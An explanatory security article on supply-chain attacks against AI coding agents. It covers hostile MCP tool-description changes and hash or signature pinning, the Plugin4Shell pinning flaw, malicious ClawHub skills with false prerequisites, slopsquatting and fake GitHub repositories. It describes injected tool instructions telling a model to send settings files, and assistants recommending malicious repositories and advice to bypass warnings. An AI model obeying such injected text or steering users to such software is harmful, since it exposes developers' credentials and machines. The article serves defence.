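Invariant Labs' definition of a rug pull requires a new tool description, and the well-known example of that is a demonstration. Check Point showed what an attacker could do with the Cursor flaw but did not report a victim. A more useful definition for developers is any change that makes a tool harmful after a user has approved it. By that definition, postmark-mcp is a clear case, because people installed a working tool and a later version stole their email.

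Hostile changes to remote tool descriptions are harder to confirm than hostile changes to packages. A new package version stays in a registry, where researchers can compare it with the old one, which is how Koi could point to the exact line that changed. A remote server can send a hostile description for an hour and then restore the old one, leaving no evidence unless someone's harness saved both versions. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence that these attacks haven't happened than it would be for packages.

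Attackers may also have had little need to change a tool's description, because code in a local package already runs with the developer's permissions, whether or not a model obeys an instruction. As models get better at refusing, changing a description becomes a less reliable way to steal something than an ordinary package update.

### Pinning a tool by its hash

Invariant Labs recommend that a harness pin both the server's version and its tools, checking the tool description against a hash before the agent uses it. A hash function turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and for a good function nobody knows how to find two texts that share one. With the common function SHA-256, the fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changes the beginning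 to ef537f25.

Suppose a team uses a remote tool called `exchange_rate`. Its description reads "Returns the exchange rate between two currencies", and its parameters are the two currencies. On Monday, a developer reads the definition and approves it. The harness then stores a hash of the name, description and parameters.

On Thursday, the operator edits the tool's description, adding an instruction for the model to send the project's settings file with each request. The harness requests the list, calculates the hash again and gets a different result. It blocks the tool and shows the developer both versions. Someone who knows nothing about prompt injection can see that a currency tool doesn't need the settings file.

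The following week, the operator restores the old description but changes the service behind it. The hash matches Monday's, so the tool works again without a prompt. The service returns the correct rate, followed by a paragraph of instructions to the agent. It could also return a slightly wrong rate or record every request. Checking the hash can't detect any of this, because the definition is identical to the one the developer approved.

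| What changed after approval | Hash of the definition | Hash of the installed package |
|---|---|---|
| A remote tool's description | Changes | No package to check |
| The remote service behind the same description | Stays the same | No package to check |
| A local package's code, with the same description | Stays the same | Changes |
| A local package's code and description | Changes | Changes |

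Checking only the hash of the tool definitions would therefore have stopped the WhatsApp demonstration but missed postmark-mcp, which a hash of the package would have caught. Neither hash is enough to check a remote service.

The hash has to cover the tool's whole definition. In Invariant Labs' test, the attack sent the stolen files out through an additional parameter. A parameter can have its own description, and a harness that checked only the tool's main description could miss an instruction in it. The harness must also treat a new tool from an approved server as unapproved, because the model reads the tool's description as soon as it is in the prompt. It should put the fields in a fixed order before calculating the hash. Otherwise, a server that lists the same parameters in a different order will cause a false alarm.

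Even a well-designed check can't determine whether a change is harmful. Most changes are corrections and new features, so frequent alarms would bring back approval fatigue. Showing developers only the words that changed makes the decision easier. A pinned definition may also have been malicious from the beginning, in which case the harness will preserve the attacker's text.

Links cause a similar problem for skills. AIR Security, a company that studies and sells controls for agent plugins, published a test skill that passed marketplaces' security checks. The skill sent the agent to a web page that AIR could edit after the approval. Editing the page wouldn't have changed a hash of the skill's files. The Hacker News (2026) concluded that a reviewer should vet what a skill links to as well as the files inside it.

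With a remote service, the developer has to rely on least privilege and treat the tool's results as untrusted input. Some teams may prefer to run the server on their own machine, where they can pin the package and check its hash. Neither option is safer in every case, because a local server also runs the supplier's code next to the developer's files, which a remote service normally can't do.

### What a signature adds

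Manish Bhatt, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Idan Habler proposed a stricter scheme, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), in June 2025. A supplier signs each tool definition with a private key, and the harness checks the signature with the matching public key. Each version of a definition is final, so any change needs a new version number and signature. The harness asks the developer for approval again when the version or the requested permissions change. ETDI can also use OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access, to state which permissions a tool has.

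A hash shows that a tool's definition has changed, and a signature also shows who changed it. If someone breaks into a server and rewrites a description without the supplier's key, the signature check fails and the harness can reject the tool without asking the developer. Signatures can expose imitations too, because a stranger who copies the name of a well-known tool can't sign as its real supplier.

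The scheme helps less when the supplier is the attacker. The operator of the fact-of-the-day tool could sign the hostile description, and so could anyone who stole the signing key. Protection would then depend on whether the developer reads the description when the harness prompts for approval again, which is still better than a silent change.

ETDI would not have stopped the change in postmark-mcp, because a signature on a tool's definition stays valid if the definition is unchanged, even when the code starts sending emails elsewhere. It might have helped earlier if the harness had shown that Postmark hadn't signed the tool. The Cursor flaw was in the command that starts a server, which a signed tool definition doesn't cover.

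A signature also protects developers only if their harness checks it. The main additions in the July specification, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), include stricter authorisation and lists that a harness can store, but not signed tool definitions.

### Plugin4Shell, where agents did not check the pin

Pinning works only if the software compares what it installed with what the developer approved. In September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of AIR Security reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI skipped this comparison for plugins. They called the flaw Plugin4Shell.

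A plugin can bundle skills, commands and MCP servers for an agent. A plugin marketplace is essentially a catalogue. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that each entry lists the source of a plugin, often a repository that the plugin's author controls. To stop the author from changing the plugin after a review, the marketplace can pin it to a commit hash. A commit hash is a 40-character fingerprint that Git, the software that records a project's history, calculates for each saved version.

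*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) traces the weakness to how the agents used the fingerprint, not to the fingerprint itself. An agent requested the pinned hash from Git and treated whatever it received as that version. But a Git branch's name can look exactly like a commit hash, and when a name could mean either, Git used the branch. A plugin author could therefore put different code on a branch named after the approved version's hash. The agent installed that code and reported that it had installed the pinned commit.

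Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit but opened it using another ambiguous name, with the same result. Constantin reports that one additional line would fix the flaw. After fetching the plugin, the agent has to use Git to check which commit it has, and stop if it isn't the pinned one.

The flaw affected plugins that people had already installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeated the faulty step. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) describes how an attack could work. A plugin author submits a clean plugin and later a harmless update, which the marketplace approves and pins. The author then creates the misleading branch, and the next automatic update installs the hostile code without the user clicking anything.

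The marketplace's reviewers would have seen only harmless code. In Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), AIR says no marketplace can guarantee the protection by itself, because the check has to run inside the agent.

The attack worked only if the attacker controlled the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over, and the site hosting the repository allowed a branch name that looks like a hash. AIR says that GitHub rejects such names, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers accept them. The many plugins on GitHub were therefore not exposed to this version of the attack. GitHub's rule may not help users of Gemini CLI, though, because the name that worked against Gemini doesn't look like a hash.

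AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem" is doubtful, because CVE-2025-54136 had already let a changed program run under an old approval. AIR also has a commercial interest, and it ends its report by saying that customers of its own marketplace were safe. However, OpenAI's changelog for Codex lists a matching fix, which supports AIR's central finding.

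### How the four vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working attacks against all four agents and told the vendors in June. It published on 17 September.

| Agent | First fixed version | What the vendor did or told users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0, which AIR checked on 12 August | Listed the new check in the changelog |
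| GitHub Copilot | None reported by late September | GitHub pointed out that its site blocks hash-like branch names |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google retired the product and directs users to Antigravity |

Anthropic responded quickly, but a developer reading its release notes to decide whether to update would have seen items about scrolling and lost connections. Digital Matters also found no CVE number for the flaw.

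GitHub's reply covers only part of the problem, because Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories on other sites, as the researchers responded in IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. GitHub's documentation also said that branch changes would not affect a pinned plugin, so a careful administrator who read it would have trusted the pin too much.

Google's response leaves existing installations of Gemini CLI exposed. Help Net Security says that Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system the attack relied on. Antigravity therefore avoids this flaw, but its users still need another way to check that a plugin is the one somebody reviewed.

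### What a developer could have noticed

Before September, an ordinary user had almost no chance of detecting the attack. The plugin came from a marketplace they trusted, the catalogue showed the approved hash and the agent reported success. A suspicious user could have used Git to check which commit was in the plugin's folder, but the agent is supposed to do that for a pinned plugin. Teaching developers to install only reviewed and pinned plugins would not have protected them.

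After AIR published, developers could check their agent's version, which sites host their plugins, and whether those plugins update automatically. Sakis expected most Claude Code and Codex users to have the fix already, because both agents update themselves and the fixes were weeks or months old. The users at risk were those who had frozen an old version of the agent. Sakis also noted, citing The Register, that nobody had reported a real attack by 21 September.

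Where no fixed version exists, turning off automatic plugin updates removes the zero-click route. The check remains broken, so a manual update can still install the wrong code. Sakis advises replacing Gemini CLI. Teams that use Copilot can restrict its plugins to repositories on GitHub, which blocks the misleading branch names.

An organisation can also copy the plugins it has reviewed into its own repository and have developers install them from there. The original author then can't create a branch in the repository that the agents use. Someone has to review and copy each update, which takes time and delays security fixes. The copied plugin may still connect to a remote MCP server, and the company that runs that server can change what it returns without touching the copy.

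## Malicious skills and extensions in agent marketplaces

An attacker can also publish a skill or extension that is hostile from its first version. The best-documented case is ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, which the malicious Cline release installed. Claude Code and Cursor use skills in the same format, so the case also matters to developers who have never used OpenClaw.

### What a skill contains and what it can do

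A skill is a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md. According to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads the file's short header when a session starts, loads the rest when a request matches the header's description, and runs any scripts the instructions call for. Most skills are mainly text. Only about 10% of the 67,453 ClawHub skills in the data released with *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) came with separate code files.

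A skill without code can still do damage, because the agent uses its own tools to carry out the skill's instructions. According to Snyk (2026), an OpenClaw skill inherits the agent's shell access, access to the user's files, credentials stored in settings and environment variables, ability to send messages, and memory that lasts between sessions. In February 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, which required no signature or security review.

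### How a false prerequisite installs a program

Koi (2026), the company that exposed postmark-mcp, gave the name ClawHavoc to a campaign that depended on a program outside the skill. The SKILL.md file described something useful, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a video summariser, then listed a helper program as a "prerequisite". It linked Windows users to a password-protected archive and Mac users to a web page with a command to paste into the terminal.

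The command was encoded, so a reader couldn't see what it did. It downloaded a script, which downloaded Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that criminals rent by the month. The program collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys developers use to log in to servers.

Either the user or the agent can carry out the set-up steps, and an agent in auto-approval mode might do so without anyone reading them. Once the program is running, the harness no longer controls what it does, and deleting the skill doesn't remove it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that some skills also scheduled a job to keep the attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill.

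Developers could have seen the false prerequisite in the skill's documentation. They had reason to suspect a helper program from an unknown account, an encoded command, or a password printed next to a download (the password keeps antivirus software from scanning the contents). Of the 703 confirmed malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub, 86.3% used a false prerequisite. Developers would avoid most of these attacks if they refused to install programs on a skill's instructions and got any tool they needed from its maker.

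That habit would not have helped with a few of the skills Koi found. Two tools for a betting market worked as advertised, but a line deep in their code gave an attacker control of the computer during an ordinary search. A weather skill sent OpenClaw's settings file to an outside website. A developer might have found the malicious code by reading every line. A sandbox without secrets or open network access would have limited the damage even if nobody had read the code.

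### Why the counts don't form a trend

By 3 February 2026, Koi had audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. On 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, Koi raised the total to 824. Between those dates, Snyk published a scan of 3,984 skills, which covered ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. Its researchers confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand, all from ClawHub, and its scanner found critical flaws in 534 skills.

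Other researchers have also counted malicious skills. *ClawdPwned* audits ClawHub using a list of common AI security risks, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirms malicious skills by their behaviour.

| Source | Skills examined | What was counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | Skills judged malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 | Skills judged malicious | 824 | About 7.7% |
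| Snyk, February 2026 | 3,984 | Malicious payloads confirmed by hand | 76 | 1.9% |
| Snyk, February 2026 | 3,984 | Skills with a critical finding from a scanner | 534 | 13.4% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Skills judged "likely malicious" | 49 | 1.9% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Skills with confirmed malicious behaviour | 157 | 0.2% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | Malicious verdicts from ClawHub's automated review | 206 | 0.3% |

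Koi's first figure and the figure in the last row were counted using different methods, so comparing them doesn't show that ClawHub became 40 times safer in four months. Even the two firms' counts from the same week in February differ by a factor of six when expressed as shares.

Part of that gap comes from how much Snyk checked. Its *Technical Report* (2026) explains that the researchers didn't have time to review every skill their scanner had flagged, so 76 is a minimum. Some of the 534 skills with critical findings may be harmless. Koi's count of 341 lies between the two, and many of the skills it counted may be among those that Snyk flagged but never reviewed.

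The firms also searched different collections. Koi audited the skills on ClawHub at the time, while Snyk used a historical copy of the marketplace. Koi doesn't say whether its later total of 824 includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. If it does, less than 7.7% of the skills that users could still install were hostile.

Copies distort the shares even more. Koi attributed 335 of its first 341 malicious skills to the ClawHavoc campaign, and many were the same skill under slightly different names. Without that campaign, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.2%. Snyk also counted a skill again when someone republished it under another name or account. In Guo and colleagues' collection, two accounts had published 81% of the malicious skills. One person with an upload script can therefore quickly change the share of a marketplace's skills that are malicious.

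Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) puts 82 skills that hid their purpose in a separate category from openly harmful skills and from security testing tools, which are offensive by design. ClawHub gave a malicious verdict to a browser tool that openly offered to bypass websites' bot checks. Such a tool may harm the websites without harming the person who installs it. Koc and colleagues say their labels are automated, and they decline to estimate how common malicious skills are.

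Koi and Snyk both sell security products, and both promoted their own scanners alongside these results. The 1,467 "malicious payloads" in the headline of Snyk's post are, according to the article itself, skills with any security flaw, including carelessly stored keys. The post also gives 10.9% as the share of ClawHub skills with hard-coded secrets. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, the research page by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, gives 0.7%. The larger figure looks like a copying error, because it matches the rate for suspicious downloads.

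The threat is real, not invented to sell products. OpenClaw acknowledges that attackers targeted ClawHub as soon as it opened, and marketplaces removed all 157 skills described in *Do Not Mention This to the User* after the researchers reported them. For training, how these skills worked is more useful than any of the percentages.

### What ClawHub changed, and what still got through

In February 2026, OpenClaw began sending every skill on ClawHub to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with about 70 antivirus programs. A VirusTotal language model also reads the whole skill and summarises what it does. ClawHub automatically approves a skill if the model classifies it as benign, adds a warning if it looks suspicious and blocks it if it looks malicious. ClawHub repeats the scan every day. OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language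 doesn't match any known virus.

ClawHub then added its own review, ClawScan, in which a language model looks for risks specific to agents. According to OpenClaw, ClawScan now weighs the results of VirusTotal, ClawHub's code checks and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner added in June that looks for hidden instructions and excessive access. Each skill also gets a Skill Card, which records the publisher, origin and abilities that ClawHub has verified.

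That same month, Unit 42 reported five malicious skills that had stayed available between February and May, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks. Two posed as assistants for a share-trading site and used almost the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, three months after Koi had described it. ClawHub had given one a "Pass" and the other no verdict. A third skill installed the same Mac malware as ClawHavoc. Another security company, JFrog, had exposed it in March, but in mid-May users could still download it and VirusTotal still rated it clean. Its README was larger than 22 MB, which a person would have noticed at once.

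The other two skills contained no conventional malware. One gave financial advice but fetched a list of links each time, so its author earned a commission on whatever the agent recommended. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, and the operator could then buy a new token before the agents did.

ClawHub removed all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. They show that hostile skills got past the checks, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Its findings also aren't fully independent of Koi's, because Palo Alto Networks now lists Koi's product among its own.

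Adding scanners helps, but they rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, found that at least one of three scanners flagged 52.8% of skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. No scanner flagged 50 of the 206, and ClawScan based its verdict on other information, such as where the skill came from. The figures for these 206 skills measure agreement with ClawHub's verdict, which may be wrong.

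ClawHub also labelled 37.8% of skills suspicious. One of them, a TV remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer, could take commands through channels that its description barely mentioned. The label was reasonable, but when warnings are this common, developers may stop paying attention to them, as they do with permission prompts.

A pass from a scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe, because detection rates also depend on the attacks in the test. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, most of which the researchers had generated to cover many kinds of attack. When they tested only skills found in the wild, which came mostly from a few large campaigns, VirusTotal's detection rate was 66 percentage points higher, and it rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

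### When the publisher is the victim

The people behind ClawHavoc were hostile from the start, whereas Cline was a trusted publisher that an attacker compromised. Two similar cases from 2025 involved extensions, programs that add features to a code editor.

In July 2025, an attacker put malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant for VS Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub token in the project's build system had broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add the code to the public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

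Tenable explains that the code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error stopped it from calling Amazon's command-line agent as intended. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) describes the code as commands to delete the user's files and cloud resources, a purpose that AWS's bulletin doesn't mention. AWS found no changes to customers' systems, cancelled the token and released a clean version, 1.85.0.

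As in the Cline case, waiting before installing the new version would have protected users, but checking the publisher would not have. Users who installed it right away were protected only by the attacker's mistake. Amazon could have prevented the attack by using a token with narrower permissions or by having a person review the changes before each release.

The second case is GlassWorm. In October 2025, Koi reported malicious versions of 13 extensions on Open VSX, an alternative to Microsoft's extension marketplace. Attackers had taken over developers' publishing accounts and added code to existing extensions, using invisible characters so that it didn't show in an editor. The code stole npm and GitHub credentials and searched for 49 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Koi also listed one extension on Microsoft's marketplace with a name similar to Cline's, which may have been an imitation by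 a hostile publisher.

Mikaël Barbero of the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, wrote in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* that developers had accidentally left publishing tokens in public repositories, where the security company Wiz found some of them. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying that attackers had not broken into Open VSX itself.

Koi and the Eclipse Foundation disagree about how far GlassWorm spread. Koi called it a worm, a program that spreads by itself, because it could use stolen credentials to infect more extensions. heise online's *Open VSX* reports that the foundation rejected that description and considered the reported 35,800 downloads exaggerated, since bots accounted for many of them. In its own list of what GlassWorm was doing at the time, Koi described the spread as still in "preparation", which fits the foundation's account better. Both had an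 interest in the answer, as Koi sells protection and the foundation runs the marketplace. Whichever account is right, the stolen credentials put other projects at risk.

A developer who read the infected file from one of these extensions in an ordinary editor might have seen nothing wrong. An automated check for invisible characters could have found them. Blocking automatic updates would have kept the bad version off machines that already had a good one.

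### Deciding whether to install one skill

Suppose a developer wants an agent to summarise failed builds and finds a suitable skill on ClawHub. The skill is a two-page SKILL.md and one short script. The publisher's account is four months old and has three other skills. The page shows 9,000 downloads and a clean verdict. The first instruction is for the user to install a "log helper" from a link.

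OpenClaw suggests asking what a skill is supposed to do, whether its code matches that description, and how much damage it could cause. In this case, the developer should not install the helper listed as a prerequisite, because an agent can already read a build log and has no obvious need for it. If they have already run the helper, they should treat the computer as compromised, disconnect it, and use a different machine to revoke every key it held.

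The decision is harder if the skill has no prerequisite. The developer then has four main pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher history | How the account has behaved so far | Whether the owner is honest and still controls the account |
| Download count | That people or programs have downloaded the skill | Whether it is safe |
| Source code | What this version instructs the agent to do and what its script does | What linked pages and later versions contain |
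| Requested permissions | What the author says the skill needs | What the skill could do with the agent's full access |

The developer should look at the publisher's other skills as well as the account's age. Snyk found one account with more than 40 malicious skills that followed the same pattern, which is easy to recognise in a list. A publisher with three ordinary skills over four months is mildly reassuring. A link from a known company's official website would be much stronger evidence of who the publisher is, although the Amazon Q case shows the limits of that evidence.

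Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts, and they saw malicious skills with many downloads before ClawHub removed them. They found no critical flaws in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, so popularity may be some evidence of safety. But the skills.sh community helps surface good skills, so that result is a poor guide to whether a skill with 9,000 downloads on ClawHub is safe.

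Source code is the best evidence for judging a small skill. The median SKILL.md among ClawHub's clean skills has about 4,000 characters, which takes a few minutes to read. The developer should also read the script and check both files for invisible characters. AIR's test skill showed that links need checking too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a published skill that downloaded its instructions again on every run.

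**Requested permissions.** A skill that summarizes builds needs little beyond the build log, so a request for an email account or a cloud key would be a reason to refuse it. A short list of permissions is weaker evidence that a skill is safe, because the skill inherits the agent's access unless the harness enforces the list. *ClawdPwned* proposes that skills declare their permissions and users confirm individual actions. Until a harness supports this, the developer has to restrict the agent's own access.

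If the code is clean and the skill fetches nothing, the developer can reasonably install that version in a sandbox with copies of a few logs, no secrets and no network access except to the model's provider. Automatic updates should stay off. The developer could also write the two pages of instructions themselves, which may take less time than vetting a stranger's for a task this simple.

### When an allowlist does better

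An internal allowlist is a list of the skills and extensions that an organisation's developers may install. After GlassWorm, Truesec advised companies to consider one for VS Code extensions. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) recommends the same for skills.

An allowlist becomes more useful as the number of developers grows. Suppose 200 developers each encounter a false prerequisite and have a 99% chance of refusing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them installs the program is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. One installation may be enough to expose the company's keys. With an allowlist, a reviewer who knows what to look for makes the decision once, and the software blocks everything else. This includes misspelt names, which ClawHavoc used in 29 imitations of ClawHub's command-line tool, and hostile projects that an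 agent suggests.

An allowlist that only names extensions would not have stopped the Amazon Q release, because most companies would have approved Amazon's extension. The list also has to specify versions, with a waiting period before a new version is added. The agent then has to check that it installed the approved version, which several agents failed to do until the Plugin4Shell fixes. Urgent security fixes need a shorter waiting period.

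The reviewers also have to be quick. If approval takes three weeks, developers will copy a skill's text into their own instruction files, which the allowlist doesn't cover. For someone working alone, or trying out skills on a disposable machine with no credentials, individual judgement and a good sandbox are enough. An allowlist is worth the delay when agents can reach production systems, customer data or the tokens used to publish a company's software.

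## Packages and repositories that agents recommend

Developers can end up with hostile software without visiting a marketplace, because a coding agent may suggest it during an ordinary task. The agent may recommend a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can then publish one under that name. It may also search the web and recommend a real repository that an attacker has made to look trustworthy.

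### How an invented name becomes a real package

A model predicts likely text, so it can produce a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes the invented name react-codeshift, which seems to combine the names of two real tools for rewriting code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Python makes such mistakes easier because the name used to import a package can differ from the name used to install it. Code that imports `yaml`, for example, needs a package called PyYAML. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) suggests that models from different companies produce some of the same wrong names because they learned from the same tutorials, which often use a package's informal name.

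To exploit this, an attacker asks models many programming questions and checks which of the suggested packages are missing from npm or PyPI, the public registry for Python. The attacker then publishes malware under one of the missing names and waits for a model to suggest it to someone else. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and Churilov notes that neither reviews a first upload. His search for invented names cost about $1,160 in model fees. Security researchers call the attack slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular name and waits for people to mistype it.

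In an example from Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting*, ChatGPT suggested installing a package to fix an error, but the installation failed because the package didn't exist. If an attacker had already registered the name, the same command could have run the attacker's code.

### Whether models still invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the recommended packages against lists from the two languages' package registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models generated 205,474 different names for nonexistent packages.

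An invented package name is more useful to an attacker if models keep repeating it. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Models repeated the name in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. Asking the agent again is therefore a poor way to check a package.

Churilov put the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, depending on the model. The best commercial models have hardly improved, since GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 3.59% in the older study. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the others at 4.8%. Smaller models are still much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the average rate for Python was 24.7% across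 eight models, including some very small ones.

Small differences between these studies don't mean much, because the researchers counted differently. Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages its code needed, while Churilov looked only at install commands and import lines. His rates fell by about a fifth when he corrected his method, mainly because he had been counting correct imports like `yaml` as invented packages.

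None of these figures describes an agent that can search a registry before it answers, which should help. In the test of eight models, adding retrieved reference material cut the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. In 2025, TrendAI's *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages* reported that, on 100 tasks, coding agents with live web search invented fewer names than models alone, but still invented some.

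The most alarming figures from 2026 are for repositories and skills, not packages. SecurityWeek reports that in tests of the HalluSquatting attack, assistants invented names in up to 85% of requests to copy a repository and up to 100% of requests for a skill. The researchers came from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Intuit, according to the OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* (2026). The attack relies on requests for popular, trending resources, which may be too new for a model to know. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents frequently recommend non-existent skills. But nobody seems to have published a 2026 rate for packages suggested by current agents that can search a registry, so it isn't clear whether that rate has fallen.

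A registry search also stops helping once an attacker registers the package name, because the search then finds a match. Until then, the search finds nothing and the agent can pick another package.

### Demonstrations and confirmed harm

ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* describes an early demonstration in which a researcher named Lanyado uploaded an empty package under a name that models had hallucinated for a Hugging Face tool. The package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the README of an Alibaba research repository included instructions to install it. Lanyado used a second dummy package to distinguish people's downloads from those of automated scanners.

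Eriksen registered react-codeshift in January 2026, after finding the name in 237 GitHub repositories. He traced it to a single change from October 2025 that added 47 model-written skills to one repository. Other people had copied the skills, mostly by forking the whole repository, and one person had put them in more than 30 of their own repositories. After an initial burst of about 74 downloads, the package got one to four a day. It was empty, so nobody was harmed. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills, which is plausible, although a download count doesn't show whether an agent or a person ran the command.

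About six months after his models invented 2,282 package names, Churilov found that other people had registered 25 of them. One had carried malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. He didn't inspect the other 22. The malicious package comes closest to a real slopsquatting attack, but Churilov documents no victim, and whoever published it may not have got the name from a model.

He also found at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware in the past. Models may have learned some of these names while the packages were still online, rather than inventing them.

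By his figures, between 2.2% and 3.4% of the models' answers contained an invented package name, and about 1.1% of those names were later registered. If models suggest the registered names about as often as the rest, roughly one answer in 3,000 contains an invented name that somebody has since registered, usually for unknown reasons. The risk is small for one developer, but a company whose agents write code all day will eventually encounter such a package.

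There is good evidence that people install invented packages and some evidence that attackers could profit from this, but no well-documented case of an attacker registering an invented name and harming someone who installed the package.

### AgentBaiting: real repositories built to be found

Attackers can publish malicious repositories for agents to find, without waiting for a model to invent one. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes a campaign called FakeGit, which published about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub. More than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. Island, which sells a secure browser for businesses, uses "AgentBaiting" to mean an agent finding such a repository on its own and passing the attacker's instructions to the user.

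The attackers copied real projects and imitated their developers, in one case with a username that differed by a single character. Each README linked to a ZIP file. One repository was presented as a tool for connecting agents to Databricks, a data analysis service, but its ZIP held only a program for running scripts and a malicious script disguised as a text file. The script was SmartLoader malware, which installs a second program that steals passwords and active login sessions. Public catalogues of skills and MCP servers listed the campaign's repositories more than 600 times, sometimes copying the README with its download link.

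Island tested three assistants without giving them a link. When its researchers asked Claude Code for a free skill for writing film-style prompts, it recommended a genuine one but offered a malicious one as an alternative. It also repeated the README's advice to click past the security warning. In other runs, Claude noticed the suspicious files and refused to recommend the repository. The researchers asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for Walmart. Gemini listed a malicious repository first, and ChatGPT called the same one the best place to start.

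These tests show that agents can find and recommend the campaign's repositories, but not how often they do. Island doesn't say how many times it ran the tests, and its requests were for free tools in narrow categories, where an attacker may have little competition. The assistants only gave advice, so a person would still have had to run the file.

The malware was already in circulation. Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories, but that count covers the whole campaign, including projects unrelated to AI. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* notes that not every download led to an infection. Nobody has shown how many victims, if any, were infected through an agent.

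Another case has better evidence of an agent's involvement. An article on longform.social describes a hostile npm package whose documentation was written to get models to recommend it. A genuine project, built for a programming competition, added the package in a commit that lists Claude Opus as co-author. The commit doesn't show whether Claude or the developer chose the package, or whether anyone lost anything.

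The download was the warning sign, as with ClawHavoc's false prerequisites. A skill or MCP server normally comes as readable source code, so Island advises rejecting any that installs through a downloaded executable. A catalogue listing doesn't show that a tool is safe, because the catalogue may have copied the attacker's README.

### Checking one suggested dependency

Suppose a developer asks an agent to turn PDF bank statements into spreadsheets. The agent suggests a Python package with a sensible name, adds it to the project's manifest (the file that lists its direct dependencies) and asks to install it. Before approving, the developer opens the package's page on PyPI.

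| What the developer finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The package exists | Nothing about whether it is safe |
| Its first release was 12 days ago | The model almost certainly didn't learn the name in training |
| The publisher has a new account and no other packages | There is no record to judge the publisher by |
| The page links to a well-known PDF library, whose own site never mentions the package | The publisher may be borrowing the library's reputation |
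| It has one version and 90 downloads | Perhaps nobody has used it |

Many people would stop at the first row, but Spracklen and colleagues warn that a package's presence on a registry doesn't make it credible. If the page had been missing, the developer should have cancelled the installation and removed the name from the manifest. Otherwise, someone could later register a package under that name, and the next build would install it.

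A package's age is the strongest clue to whether the model invented it. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training data ends, even if it exists by the time anyone checks. An agent with web search could have found a new package instead of inventing it, so the developer should ask for the page the agent used and read it.

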